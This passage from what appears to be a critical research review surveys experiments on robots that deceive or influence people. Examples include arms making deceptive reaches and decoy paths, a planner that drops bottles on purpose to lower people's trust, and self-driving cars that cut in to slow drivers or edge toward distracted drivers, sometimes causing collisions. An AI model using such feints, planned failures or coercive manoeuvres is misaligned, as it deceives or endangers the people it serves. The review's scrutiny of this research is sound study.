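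So hiding the truth led some people to form a definite belief, which was wrong in a good share of cases. A designer can't assume that a robot's ambiguous motion only conceals its plans. Whether to call the result deception depends on how much the designer should have known about how people draw conclusions from incomplete information.

In the fourth study, 120 people watched clips of a real seven-joint arm instead of a dot. The deceptive reach again fooled far more of them than the direct one. Their comments fit the principle of rational action, since several said that starting to the left would be inefficient if the robot were reaching for the bottle on the right. When the arm began to turn, some explained this away, for instance as the robot getting its hand to the correct angle.

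A few viewers guessed correctly from the start, but their reasoning relied on a mistaken idea of how the arm bends. They score the same as someone who saw through the feint. A correct answer therefore does not prove that a person understood the robot, and it is weak evidence of how they would handle the next movement.

### Whether people notice the trick

In the sixth study, 12 people played against the robot in person. They had to work out which of two bottles it was about to grab and take that bottle first, and they scored more points for being quicker. The arm reached straight for its bottle in two practice rounds, then reached deceptively in the third round.

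Seven of the 12 thought that the robot had misled them on purpose. Of the other five, three attributed the movement to mechanics, saying for example that the arm had to stretch out, and two thought that a programmer had designed it by hand. Dragan and colleagues count these two as seeing no intention, because neither believed that the robot had reasoned about them. But since both thought that a person had planned the misleading movement, up to nine of the 12 may have seen some design behind it.

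The wording of the questions may have raised that number. The researchers first asked whether the arm had seemed to be going for the other bottle and, if so, whether that was intentional. These questions might have made people suspicious of a movement they had thought nothing of. Together with the tea orders, where people wrongly accused a planner of trickery, this result suggests that people's impressions are an unreliable guide to whether a robot's motion was intended to deceive them.

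After the deceptive round, people trusted the robot less and thought it was a better opponent. They also found it more engaging, though this change was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust seemed to fall further among people who thought the deception was deliberate, but this is weak evidence because the two groups compared had only seven and five people. No comparison group played a third round against an honest robot, so some of the changes could have come from people doing badly rather than from the deception.

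One participant's trust did not fall, because the robot had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had played fair but said they now knew it could trick them. Their lower trust looks like a sensible response to having a more accurate picture of the robot, although a drop in trust after deception is often treated as damage.

### Deceiving the same person six times

The seventh study tested what happens when a robot uses deceptive motion repeatedly. Dragan and colleagues recruited 60 people and got usable data from 51. Participants watched a dot move in six different scenes. Halfway through each path they guessed the dot's goal, and then they saw where it went.

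In the first round, the decoy fooled everyone, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40 per cent. By the sixth round, the decoy was significantly less effective than the ambiguous path. With two goals, a robot that always signals the wrong one is giving away the right one, and all that people have to do is pick the opposite. (With three goals, knowing that the robot always signals a decoy would rule out only one of them, so the trick might last longer.)

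The researchers also tried a strategy based on a simple game, in which the person wins a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess, and the robot gets the reverse. The person does best to pick the opposite of what the robot signals if it sends false signals more than half the time, and to believe it if it sends them less than half the time. At exactly half, the person can only expect to break even either way. The robot therefore opened with a decoy, when nobody was suspicious, and then chose at random between a decoy and legible motion.

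The robot happened to use the decoy in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and legible motion in rounds 3 and 5. This mixture produced more wrong answers overall than either of the other strategies. People still tended to believe the robot's signals in the last round because some had been true. The researchers expect people to end up wrong about half the time over a much longer series.

The legible movements in rounds 3 and 5 kept people believing the robot, which made the decoy in each following round work. Someone who saw only clips of those two rounds would have no complaint. As with selected driving clips, an evaluator would need to see the whole sequence, or the rule that produced it, to notice this effect.

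Few experiments on deceptive motion go beyond a single encounter. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) studied a robot that teases people while handing something over, as Turkish ice cream sellers do. Each participant had one deceptive handover and one without deception. The paper warns that with repetition, the novelty could wear off or people could lose more trust in the robot.

### What a guess about the goal leaves out

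Asking people for both a guess and a confidence rating is a good way to find out whether a movement has created a false belief. Accuracy alone can't show this, because half of a group guessing at random between two goals will also be wrong. A decoy makes people confident in the wrong goal. These experiments therefore solidly support the claim that a planner can inform or deceive people about a goal, at least briefly and in simple scenes.

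Tests of legible motion can't show whether the robot has steered anyone into acting against their own interests. An arm that reaches early and clearly for the lighter of two cups would score equally well whether its software chose the movement to help the person or to leave them the heavy cup. The test doesn't record which cup the viewer would have picked up, or whether they would have minded being left the heavy one.

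Viewers usually have nothing to lose, either. Wallkotter and colleagues paid their viewers 60 cents for completing the survey, with no penalty for a wrong guess. In the tea study, people had a job to do, but the robot was working toward the same goal, and confusing them would not have helped achieve it.

The bottle game comes closest, since a successful feint lost the person points. But it was openly a contest, where players aren't entitled to assume that their opponent's movements are sincere. A footballer who sends the goalkeeper the wrong way deceives the goalkeeper and benefits from it, but few people would call that manipulation. The harder cases involve a robot that people believe is on their side. To study those, an experimenter has to give people a reward of their own, let them act on their beliefs, and compare what they earn with what they would have earned beside an honest robot.

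## Shared-task experiments with robots that mislead or withhold information

Losey and Sadigh ran an experiment with a simulated pendulum in which people could act on their beliefs about a robot. Ten volunteers, aged 18 to 29, used a keyboard to move an on-screen cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. A virtual robot pushed the same cart. Whenever a volunteer stopped pressing keys, the robot had to balance the pole alone, so volunteers could leave as much of the work to it as they liked.

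Each person practised without the robot, then did five trials with each of its two versions. The helpful version always pushed against the pole's tilt. The unbalancing version pushed with the tilt at the start of a trial, tipping the pole further. Losey and Sadigh expected people to respond by taking over. Half of the volunteers worked with the unbalancing version first.

| Measure | Helpful version | Unbalancing version | p-value |
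|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time people pressed keys | Lower | Higher | Below 0.001 |
| Share of the time the pole was upright | Higher | Lower | Below 0.05 |
| Felt they understood what the robot wanted (out of 7) | 5.45 | 5.05 | 0.38 |
| Thought the robot wanted the pole upright, as they did (out of 7) | 5.60 | 3.45 | Below 0.01 |
| Said they adapted to the robot (out of 7) | 3.75 | 5.10 | Below 0.01 |

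People worked harder with the unbalancing version of the robot and got a worse result. Losey and Sadigh conclude that this version misled people, since they felt they understood it but doubted that its objective was to keep the pole upright. If so, the robot misled people about its objective in the way that a decoy path misleads them about a robot's goal.

### Whether the pendulum robot misled anyone

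The score for the robot's objective combines two statements, "The robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright" and "The robot had a different objective than I did". Disagreeing with the first lowers the score, and so does agreeing with the second. But Losey and Sadigh rewarded the robot both for keeping the pole upright, which was also the person's goal, and for getting the person involved. Someone who disagreed with the first statement was therefore wrong, while someone who agreed with the second was at least partly right. Either response could explain the drop from 5.60 to 3.45.

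The score of 3.45 is also a little below the scale's midpoint of 4. On average, people seem to have been unsure of the robot's objective rather than convinced of a false one.

It is debatable whether this robot had an objective, because Losey and Sadigh wrote both pushing rules by hand and the software never predicted what anyone would believe. The idea for the unbalancing rule came from their model of a trusting person. The experiment can show how people react to a robot that behaves this way, but not whether a planner would find the behaviour by itself. Losey and Sadigh did test a planner in a simulated table-pushing task, but with simulated people.

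The survey tests appear to treat 20 answers from ten people as if they came from 20 people. This overstates the evidence, because a person's answers to two similar statements are likely to agree. If each person's two answers were perfectly correlated, the p-value would be about 0.01 for the robot's objective and about 0.07 for adapting. The result for people's doubts about the objective would still be statistically significant, but the evidence that they felt they had adapted would be weak.

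People's beliefs about the robot's goal aren't needed to explain the rise in effort, because a pole that a robot is tipping over needs more correcting whatever they believe. Marchal–Crespo, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Learning a locomotor task*, had 22 healthy people move one leg in time with the other, which a robot was moving for them. When the robot pushed the active leg further off course in proportion to its error, the leg's muscles worked significantly harder than when the robot followed along. Random pushes did not significantly increase muscle activity and did not make errors larger, so the extra work seems to have come from correcting bigger errors.

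People may also have put in unusually little effort with the helpful version. Rehabilitation researchers call this "slacking", which Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, defines as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when errors are small. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* attributes slacking to help beyond what the task requires, which makes the exercise less challenging and so less motivating. A robot that keeps the pole steady creates these conditions, so slacking could explain some of the difference between the two versions.

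A few extra conditions would separate these explanations:

| Control condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No robot | Whether the unbalancing version raises effort above its normal level or the helpful one lowers it |
| The same pushes, described to people as gusts of wind | How much of the extra effort comes from the tilt alone |
| The same pushes, after telling people what the robot's reward is | Whether the extra effort depends on a false belief |
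| Both versions behaving identically after the opening seconds, with effort measured only then | Whether people go on working once there is no longer a disturbance to correct |

The wind condition would be especially informative because if people pressed the keys just as much when they blamed the wind, their beliefs about the robot would have had little or no effect on their key presses. In the last condition, someone who had given up on the robot should keep working after the pole was steady again, while someone who had only been correcting a tilt should let go. The experimenters would also have to report the two statements about the robot's objective separately.

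Even if the robot misled people, it is unclear whether it exploited them. They kept the pole up for less time, so they did worse at the goal they shared with the robot. But the experiment assigned no penalty to pressing keys, so we can't tell whether the extra effort left them worse off. Losey and Sadigh's own standard of exploitation also requires a comparison with people who were forewarned and suspicious, and the experiment had no such group.

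### Dropping bottles to protect a wine glass

A robot may also have reason to mislead people when both get the same reward. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), people and a robot arm cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object. The team gets 1 point if the robot clears a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass, and nothing if the person steps in. The team loses nothing if the robot drops a bottle, 4 points if it drops the can and 9 if it drops the glass.

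The robot's planner estimates how much the person trusts the robot on a scale from 1 to 7. It learned from the reactions of 222 people online that trust rises when the robot succeeds and falls when it fails. It also learned that people who trust the robot less are more likely to step in, especially when it reaches for the glass.

Chen and colleagues then tested the planner with 201 people online and 20 in person, using a robot that never dropped anything. The robot moved the bottles first and left the glass until people had seen it succeed. People stepped in when it went for the glass 31 per cent less often online and 71 per cent less often in person than those whose robot started with the glass. The robot changed people's behaviour by giving them accurate beliefs about it.

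Chen and colleagues ran the next version only in simulation. They assumed that the robot would drop the glass nine times out of ten, cut the reward for clearing a bottle to 0.3 points, and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. In the best plan they found, the robot starts with the can to see whether the person steps in. If the person doesn't, the robot infers that they trust it too much and deliberately fails with all three bottles. When it then reaches for the glass, the person will probably stop it.

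Letting this robot take the glass yields an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, while failing with the bottles loses at most 0.9 points. The pretence therefore benefits both sides if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to step in at the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that tried to keep trust as high as possible.

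The person ends up rightly wary of letting the robot near the glass, but only because the robot has misled them about the bottles. This happens partly because the model represents trust as a single number, so the planner can't lower it for the glass without lowering it for everything else. Chen and colleagues also point out that their arm can't speak. A robot that could warn people about its record with glasses wouldn't have to drop bottles to lower their trust.

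Nobody knows how people would react if they discovered that a robot had failed on purpose for their benefit. The nearest evidence comes from *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, in which the robot's feints were meant as fun and had little consequence for people. People found the teasing handover more enjoyable and engaging than a straight one, and rated the robot as slightly more competent. But they trusted it less, rating it as less reliable, less ethical and less benevolent, and they felt less safe with it.

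### Two blocks and a robot of unknown ability

A robot can also serve a shared reward by revealing nothing about its abilities. Sagheb and colleagues simulated a task in which a person and a robot move together along a line with two blocks. The near block, worth 1 point, is at 0, and the far block, worth 2, is at 2. On each step the person can move the pair 0.2 left or right or do nothing, and the robot adds a movement of 0.1. A "capable" robot can move either way, but a "confused" one can only move left. The pair start at 0.6 and have five steps, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot is capable.

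According to Sagheb and colleagues, both kinds of robot should then go left on every step, which earns the pair 1 point.

It looks as though they could do better. Suppose the person moves right on the first step, just to see what happens. A capable robot moves right as well, which takes them to 0.9, and four more steps of 0.3 are enough to reach the far block. A confused robot moves left, so they get only to 0.7. The person then turns back, and they reach the near block in three steps, with one to spare. The average reward is

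0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

which is more than the 1 point they get by going straight to the near block.

But this works only if the person learns the robot's type from that one step. In principle they could, because a confused robot can't move to the right, but the simulated person changes their mind much more gradually. In a variant that starts at 1.0, a capable robot will head for the far block if the person unexpectedly moves to the right. Even after the robot helps to reach that block, the person is only 40 per cent sure that the robot is capable.

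Someone who learns this slowly is better off not testing the robot. After two steps to the right with a capable robot, the pair are at 1.2. If the person is still unconvinced and turns back, the remaining three steps cover only 0.9, so they finish at neither block. With a confused robot, they would be at 0.8 after two steps and could still get back to the near block. Testing for two steps and then turning back without an answer is therefore worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 points, less than not testing.

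Task length matters too. If the task had four steps instead of five, even a capable robot couldn't help the person get from 0.6 to the far block, so knowing the robot's type would be useless. In simulations, Sagheb and colleagues found that opacity could be best in very short tasks even for ideal learners, who can tell the robots apart as soon as their actions differ. Opacity was best more often for forgetful people, who returned to their original belief after every step.

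Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the opposite choice with 60 people, who cleared cups and bottles from a table over three rounds with the robot that can't lift a full bottle at the far end of its reach. If the robot does nothing, the team clears two objects a round. If it tries for both bottles and fails, the team clears none that round, but can clear four in each later round once the person has learned to empty the full bottle. The planner's calculations used a 90 per cent chance that the person would learn. At that rate, a team whose robot fails in the first round would clear an average of about 7.6 objects over three rounds, compared with 6 if the robot does nothing. Over two rounds, the average would be only 3.6, compared with 4.

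Teams whose robot failed straight away scored 42 to 52 per cent more than teams whose robot assumed that people would learn everything about it from any action. The second robot began by reaching for the nearer bottle, and six of the ten people in one group then had no idea that the far one would be a problem. After seeing a robot fail with the far bottle, 73 per cent of people knew what to do in the next round. The experimenters helped by telling them that the robot had exceeded the limits of its motors and explaining what that meant. Without this explanation, people might have learned more slowly, which would have made the early failure less useful.

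An opaque robot can also leave people with a false belief. In the example that starts at 0.6, the simulated person initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot is capable. After seeing it go left, the person lowers that chance to zero, even if the robot is capable and chose to go left. Someone who understood that capable and incapable robots would both go left would have stayed at 20 per cent.

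The robot isn't exploiting the person through this false belief, because it has no reward of its own to gain at their expense, and for a slow learner the near block was the best available outcome. The belief could still do harm later if the person carried something heavy because they were sure the robot couldn't. The robot doesn't account for that harm because its calculation ends after five steps.

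### People working with opaque robots

Sagheb and colleagues then tested whether real people would also score more with an opaque robot than with a transparent one, which earned extra points for revealing its type. In their online study, 30 people shared control of a simulated car with a robot in three situations: passing another car, turning and parking. Each drive lasted three steps. At each step, the person picked a movement from a menu, the robot chose its own at the same time, and the car followed the sum of the two.

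People scored significantly more with the opaque robot overall, and in passing and turning separately. The overall test treats 180 pairs of drives as independent, although each person contributed six of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. People showed no clear preference for sharing control with either robot. Most rated the two about the same, rather than splitting into two opposing camps as Sagheb and colleagues had thought they might.

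In the in-person study, 13 people each built eight towers with a robot arm, taking turns adding blocks until the tower had six. A capable robot could pick up any block, while a confused one could pick up only the smaller ones. After each tower, people guessed which kind they had worked with. They were right 75 per cent of the time with the transparent robot and 48 per cent with the opaque one, which is no better than chance. The opaque robot therefore hid its ability, and people again scored more with it (p < 0.001) but did not clearly prefer either robot.

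The scoring offers a simpler explanation for the higher scores. The team gained half a point when the robot and the person chose the same block and lost half a point when they chose different ones, while a taller block added only a tenth of a point. A mismatch instead of a match therefore lowered the score by a full point, as much as ten taller blocks would add. The opaque robot picked the same blocks whether it was capable or confused, so people could match it without knowing which it was. The transparent robot's choices depended on its type, which people had to work out first. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that the opaque robot's consistency may have helped.

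Researchers could separate secrecy from consistency by adding a robot that chooses at random, regardless of its type. It would hide its ability as well as the opaque robot does, but people couldn't predict its choices. If people's scores with this robot fell to or below their scores with the transparent robot, consistency would explain the opaque robot's advantage. Researchers could also tell people the robot's type before they start, so that they would know its ability and could still benefit from consistent choices.

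The comparison also favours the opaque robot by design. Sagheb and colleagues chose tasks so short that their model recommends opacity, and the transparent robot gave up some of the shared reward to reveal itself. The results suggest that the model predicts people's scores reasonably well in tasks this short, but they are no reason to make robots opaque in a job that two partners do together every day.

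The studies show that a robot can withhold information from people without making them worse off. In the tower task, people earned a bonus for high-scoring towers, and the robot that told them less helped them score more. This robot would count as manipulative under a test based on covertness but not under one based on harm.

### Showing what the robot thinks the user wants

In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the robot's hidden state is its guess about which object the user wants. Users who learn this guess can act on it at once, by letting go of the controls or correcting the robot.

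Twenty people used a game controller to steer a dot toward one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. The robot helped, either by the most efficient path or with one of two degrees of legibility. Halfway through each of 15 trials, the software paused and asked people whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. In a further trial of each kind, they rated the robot's help.

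| Kind of help | Said the robot understood them | Correctly named its guess | Intuitiveness (out of 10) | Collaboration (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 38% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| Moderately legible | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| Strongly legible | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

With two targets, 54 per cent is close to chance, so people learned almost nothing about the robot's guess from efficient help. Moderate legibility was nearly as informative as strong legibility, which some people found too assertive. Fifteen other people then tried legible help with a real robot arm, and it reduced their effort but took longer. They rated it 8.25 for intuitiveness, compared with 5.08 for efficient help, and the difference in their collaboration ratings was almost as large.

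These results are consistent with those for opaque robots. The dot and the arm took long enough to reach their targets for an early signal to be useful, and people understood the signal almost at once. The block example showed that both conditions matter. Users also knew which target they wanted, so they could check the robot's guess against it. The tower builders had no similar way to check whether a robot was capable.

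Legible help changes the robot's path as well as what people know, so the path itself could account for some of the saved effort. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the robot's way of sharing control the same and changing only the pictures or sounds that told people its guess about the goal. People still made fewer corrections when they received this feedback, which is better evidence that the information itself helps. Telling people how likely the robot considered each possible goal brought no consistent benefit over telling them only the most likely one, so a robot can leave out much of what it has calculated without making cooperation worse.

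A robot can even help people by remaining noncommittal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, a robot helps someone cook without knowing whether they want a salad or a stew. It tends to do the steps that both dishes require, which leaves the person with the steps specific to their dish. When the person adds kale to the bowl or the pan, the robot learns which dish they are making. The robot has steered the person into revealing their goal, but the person wanted help, and the robot can now help them better.

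A legible movement can still mislead. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the robot takes 40 per cent of the control while it is less than 60 per cent sure of its guess, and as much as 80 per cent when it is confident and close to the target. But the direction in which it pushes depends only on which target it rates most likely, so a robot that is 55 per cent sure pushes in the same emphatic direction as one that is 95 per cent sure. In either case, the robot takes over completely if the user lets go of the controller.

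Such a movement truthfully shows the robot's best guess but can make the robot look more certain than it is. A designer could deliberately exaggerate that apparent certainty to get users to hand over control sooner, and asking users whether they felt understood would not reveal the exaggeration.

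## Experiments on cars and drones that get people to yield

A robot can change what people do without changing what they believe. If a self-driving car pulls into the lane just ahead of another driver, that driver will brake whether or not they know where the car is going. They may also learn something from the same movement, so in traffic it is hard to separate informing drivers from putting pressure on them.

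### Planning through the driver's response

Self-driving cars have traditionally treated other vehicles as moving obstacles, predicting where each one will go and staying out of its way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argue in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that other drivers react to what the car does. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes how cars that ignore these reactions get stuck at four-way stops or never get to merge on a highway.

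Sadigh and colleagues plan the car's movements as a Stackelberg game in which the car goes first. The software carries out one search inside another:

Driver's response to a plan u_R: the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

Car's plan: the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, driver's response to u_R)

Here u_R is the car's steering and acceleration over the next few moments, u_H is the driver's, and R_R and R_H are their rewards. The software estimates R_H from recordings of people driving in a simulator. The car carries out the first step of its plan, observes what happens and plans again.

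Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, explains this simplification: a full game, in which each side reasons about the other, takes too long to solve, and people don't solve games when they drive. The simplified model assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as given and never tries to influence the car in return. Sadigh expects this model to fail with adversarial drivers but to work well enough in everyday traffic.

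A small example with invented figures shows where the influence comes from. The car chooses how far to move into the driver's lane, r, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The driver chooses a speed, h, in metres per second.

Driver's reward = −(h − 30)² − 20rh

Car's reward = −h − 10r²

The driver prefers to travel at 30, but the driver's penalty for speed grows the further the car intrudes. The car scores more when the driver is slower and loses points for leaving its own lane. If the software treated the driver's speed as fixed, it would keep the car in its lane, because moving over could only lose points. But the driver's best response is h = 30 − 10r, where h is the driver's speed and r is how far the car intrudes. Software that accounts for this response chooses r = 0.5, which slows the driver to 25.

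The car's reward rises from −30 to −27.5, while the driver's falls from 0 to −275. Slowing down is still the driver's best choice, since staying at 30 would give them −300. The software uses the driver's reward only to predict what they will do, so the 275 points they lose don't count against the car's plan.

### Merging in front, blocking lanes and backing up

In simulations, a car controlled by Sadigh and colleagues' planner merged in front of drivers to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that they would go first. It also merged in front of drivers when its only objective was to reach its destination sooner. Nobody programmed these manoeuvres or any signals.

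Ten people with at least two years' driving experience then drove alongside the car in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's objective rewarded speed and avoiding collisions. In the other conditions, it also rewarded a particular effect on the person's driving. People drove more slowly, moved left or right, and went first at the junction significantly more often when the car's objective rewarded that effect. They didn't respond exactly as the model predicted, but the predictions were accurate enough for the car to influence them as intended.

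The three manoeuvres put different amounts of pressure on a driver:

| Manoeuvre | What drivers can learn from it | What happens if they carry on as before |
|---|---|---|
| Merging in front | The car is taking their lane | They may hit it |
| Blocking two of three lanes | Which lane is free | They stay behind the car |
| Backing up at a junction | The car is giving way | Both cars wait a little longer |

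Merging in front of a driver works mainly by making it dangerous for them to keep going at the same speed, and they may fully understand what the car is doing. In the terms of Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, the objection to this is based on agency, because the car makes one of the driver's options worse.

Backing up comes closer to communication. Dragan says that reversing makes it safer for the person to go and so "effectively" signals to them. But in the planner's model, drivers already know what the car is about to do, so reversing can't signal anything and works only by creating more space. Real drivers may have taken it as an invitation, but the study measured only how they drove.

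To test whether reversing works by informing drivers that the car will wait, an experimenter could tell some drivers this beforehand. If these drivers went first just as often when the car stood still as when it reversed, the reversing must have worked by informing people. Cutting in is different, because drivers who knew that a car was about to do it would still have to brake.

Sadigh also describes a car that edges into people's lanes to find out whether they are paying attention. It earns extra points for reducing its uncertainty about this. Eight people drove near the car while either watching the road or playing a game on a phone. The car identified distracted drivers more accurately by edging over, braking in front of them or creeping into a junction than by only observing them.

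Distracted drivers are the least able to respond safely to such a test. The car usually backed off when it detected distraction, but Sadigh reports that it sometimes got dangerously close to the other vehicle or hit it.

### Drivers who stop giving way

Drivers in these experiments met the car a limited number of times. Sagheb and colleagues tested whether a car with this kind of Stackelberg planner could keep influencing the same people over 36 encounters, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or try to pass. Another ten drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals.

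The two sides had these rewards at each moment:

Car: −(driver's speed) − 10 for a collision

Driver: (driver's speed) − 10 for leaving the road − 100 for a collision

The second formula also produced the score that participants saw on the screen. In the planner's model, the penalty for a collision was therefore ten times as large for drivers as for the car, which gave drivers a strong reason to back down.

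People yielded to the car at first. By the last encounter, online participants passed it significantly more often than they had in the first, and in-person participants made significantly more progress along the road. The online results for the roundabout were the exception, because people there had rarely yielded even at the start. Sagheb and colleagues say that the online participants learned to ignore the car's pushes, while the in-person participants learned to anticipate and avoid them.

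The in-person drivers had practised on empty roads until they reached expert scores, so they weren't just learning the controls. They may still have been learning how to get past another vehicle, which an empty road doesn't teach. A comparison group could have tested this by meeting an ordinary car 35 times and the influential car only at the end. If the comparison drivers had yielded in that last encounter, it would have shown that the original drivers had learned about the influential car in particular.

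Viewers of the deceptive dot had to recognize that its signal was false before they could adapt. Drivers only had to discover that they could get past a car that cut in, which didn't require guessing at its objective.

### A model of people whose responses change

Sagheb and colleagues replace the Stackelberg planner's unchanging driver with a model in which a person can change at two levels:

Person's action = π(s, z)

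Next z = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

Next φ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

The situation on the road is s, the actions of the robot and the person are a_R and a_H, and the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, is z. The person changes strategy in response to the robot according to a rule, φ, which can also change. For example, a driver might begin with the rule "become defensive when the robot cuts in" and, after ten encounters, switch to "speed up when the robot cuts in". The function g_s describes the change in strategy, and g_l describes the change in the rule.

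The robot can't observe z or φ, so it estimates them from what the person does and plans its actions partly for their effect on later encounters. In principle, the best plan might give up an advantage now to keep a driver responsive later, but the calculation is usually too large to solve exactly. Sagheb and colleagues show that the Stackelberg planner is one simplified version of this calculation, in which the person's rule never changes.

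They tested the model on simulated drivers who started out reacting to the car but became assertive if it merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters. A collision made them defensive again. Over 100 encounters, the car with the new planner had fewer collisions than the Stackelberg car and held drivers back more. It could keep its influence over these drivers by cutting in only every other time, which would never make them assertive. The driver types the new planner considered also included the ones it met in the simulation, which may not be true with real people.

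### A drone that keeps people uncertain

For a drone, Sagheb and colleagues used a simpler approximation that looks only one step ahead. It treats φ as the person's belief about the drone's objective and adds a term to the drone's reward:

λ × H(person's belief at the next step)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when someone is sure of one possibility and highest when they think all of them are equally likely. The designer chooses λ, which sets how many points the drone gets for keeping people uncertain. The drone also gets points for flying forward quickly and not hitting anyone.

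Legible motion has the opposite aim. When there are two possibilities, entropy in bits also shows how both differ from a decoy:

| Person's belief in the truth | Entropy | Who would seek this belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | A legible planner |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | A planner rewarded for uncertainty |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | A planner using a decoy |

A decoy therefore scores as badly on entropy as legible motion does. The uncertainty reward is closer to the ambiguous strategy for deceptive motion, but that strategy hides a robot's destination on one occasion, while the drone was meant to hide its objective over many encounters.

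The drone switched at random between giving way to anyone within a large radius and giving way only to people who came much closer, so people were right to be unsure which to expect. They could still be mistaken about the drone's objective, since it penalised collisions equally in both modes.

Unlike a feint, this kind of influence can work even when people know about it. If people read a notice saying that the drone sometimes gives way late, they would still have to allow for that every time they crossed its path.

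Eleven people walked back and forth across a room, carrying blocks to build a tower, while the drone crossed their path. Each person encountered the drone 25 times under the uncertainty reward and 25 times under a Stackelberg planner, which always gave way at the same distance. The drone spent significantly less time reversing under the uncertainty reward, and Sagheb and colleagues conclude that this reward got people to yield more consistently.

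The measurements don't quite establish that. A drone that sometimes waits until people are very close before giving way may reverse less even if they walk exactly as before. The study measured how long the drone spent in reverse, but it reports no separate measure of how often people stopped or slowed down. To separate the explanations, researchers could test one drone that always gives way late and another that always gives way early, and record the walkers' movements. If unpredictability matters, people should yield more to the drone that switches than a mixture of the results for the other two would predict.

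Evidence that the Stackelberg drone lost influence is also weak. The drone reversed for longer in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The reported p-value of 0.09 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.18.

### Three cars and 180 encounters

In their last study, Sagheb and colleagues had 20 people drive in a simulator alongside three versions of a self-driving car. The first used the Stackelberg planner. The second added random noise to that planner's actions, which was meant to make the car harder to anticipate. The third used the full model, in which people's responses change. Each person encountered each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for a total of 180 encounters per person. As in the 36-encounter study, the cars were rewarded for slowing people down.

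All three versions influenced people at first, but only the third kept its influence. In both settings, people made significantly less progress around the third car than around either of the others. At the intersection, it still crossed in front of people after 30 encounters, and it had fewer collisions than the other two cars. On the highway, it had about as many collisions as the noisy car.

People rated this car harder to predict than the others, and agreed more strongly that they had changed their inputs because of its behaviour. Sagheb and colleagues treat low predictability as a sign of success, because people who can anticipate a robot can plan around it. Engineers who work on legible motion would normally consider the same rating a fault.

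Partly random actions weren't enough to keep people yielding to the noisy car. They found it easier to predict than the third car and learned to get past it. They may have recognized that it would keep trying to cut in, even if they couldn't tell exactly where it would be.

The ratings show that people noticed the car was affecting their driving, so the influence wasn't entirely covert, but they don't show what people thought the car was trying to do. Someone who thought it was a clumsy driver and someone who realised it was holding them back could both have said that it was unpredictable and that they had changed their driving because of it.

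### Whether slowing people down makes them safer

Sagheb and colleagues argue that robots will influence people whether or not anyone plans for it. Drivers may learn to be aggressive from a car that always gives way or from one that always cuts in, so they would rather regulate this influence than ignore it. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh similarly says that cars planned with this influence in mind are more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer.

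The argument is reasonable, especially when someone is speeding, but the car's objective in these tests was a poor measure of safety. The car earned points for every reduction in a driver's speed, even below a safe speed, so it scored higher when a driver stopped than when they drove at the speed limit. The drivers' own score rose with their speed. Adding the two rewards together cancels out speed and leaves only the penalties for collisions and leaving the road, so the car gained exactly what drivers lost when it slowed them down.

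The lower number of collisions at the intersection is some evidence of safety. However, all three cars were designed to hold people back, so the study lacks a comparison with a car that kept out of drivers' way, which might have had no collisions. A fairer test would include such a car, and would reward the influential car only for slowing drivers who are speeding and for preventing crashes.

Planners may also have to weigh one driver's interests against everyone else's. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) proposes that self-driving cars influence how human drivers arrange themselves so that a road can carry more traffic, and it acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" those drivers. A driver who has to change lanes as a result may arrive later so that others arrive sooner. Sadigh also reports simulations in which the average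 delay in the best outcome with altruistic self-driving cars was a quarter of that in the worst outcome when everyone chose selfishly. But those cars reduced congestion by taking longer routes themselves, so the result lends little support to cutting in front of people.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that game-based planning is making cars more aggressive and proposes a formal measure of courtesy. In the earlier lane example, penalising the car by 2 per cent of the loss it causes the driver would be enough to make staying in its own lane the best plan. The percentage depends on the example's invented figures, but any such penalty makes the driver's losses count in choosing the plan, rather than only in predicting what the driver will do.

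### Punishing drivers who push in

Overly cautious cars have the opposite problem, since people can exploit them. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee et al., 2019) studied this with an online game in which a person and a virtual self-driving car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The one that starts closer has the right of way. People played 20 rounds, earning 13 cents a round minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

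For 18 people, the car always backed off to avoid a collision. For another 37, it did the same, but if someone pushed in, the car punished them in the next round by driving onto the bridge and blocking it for 18 seconds. If that person then behaved properly, the car went back to cooperating.

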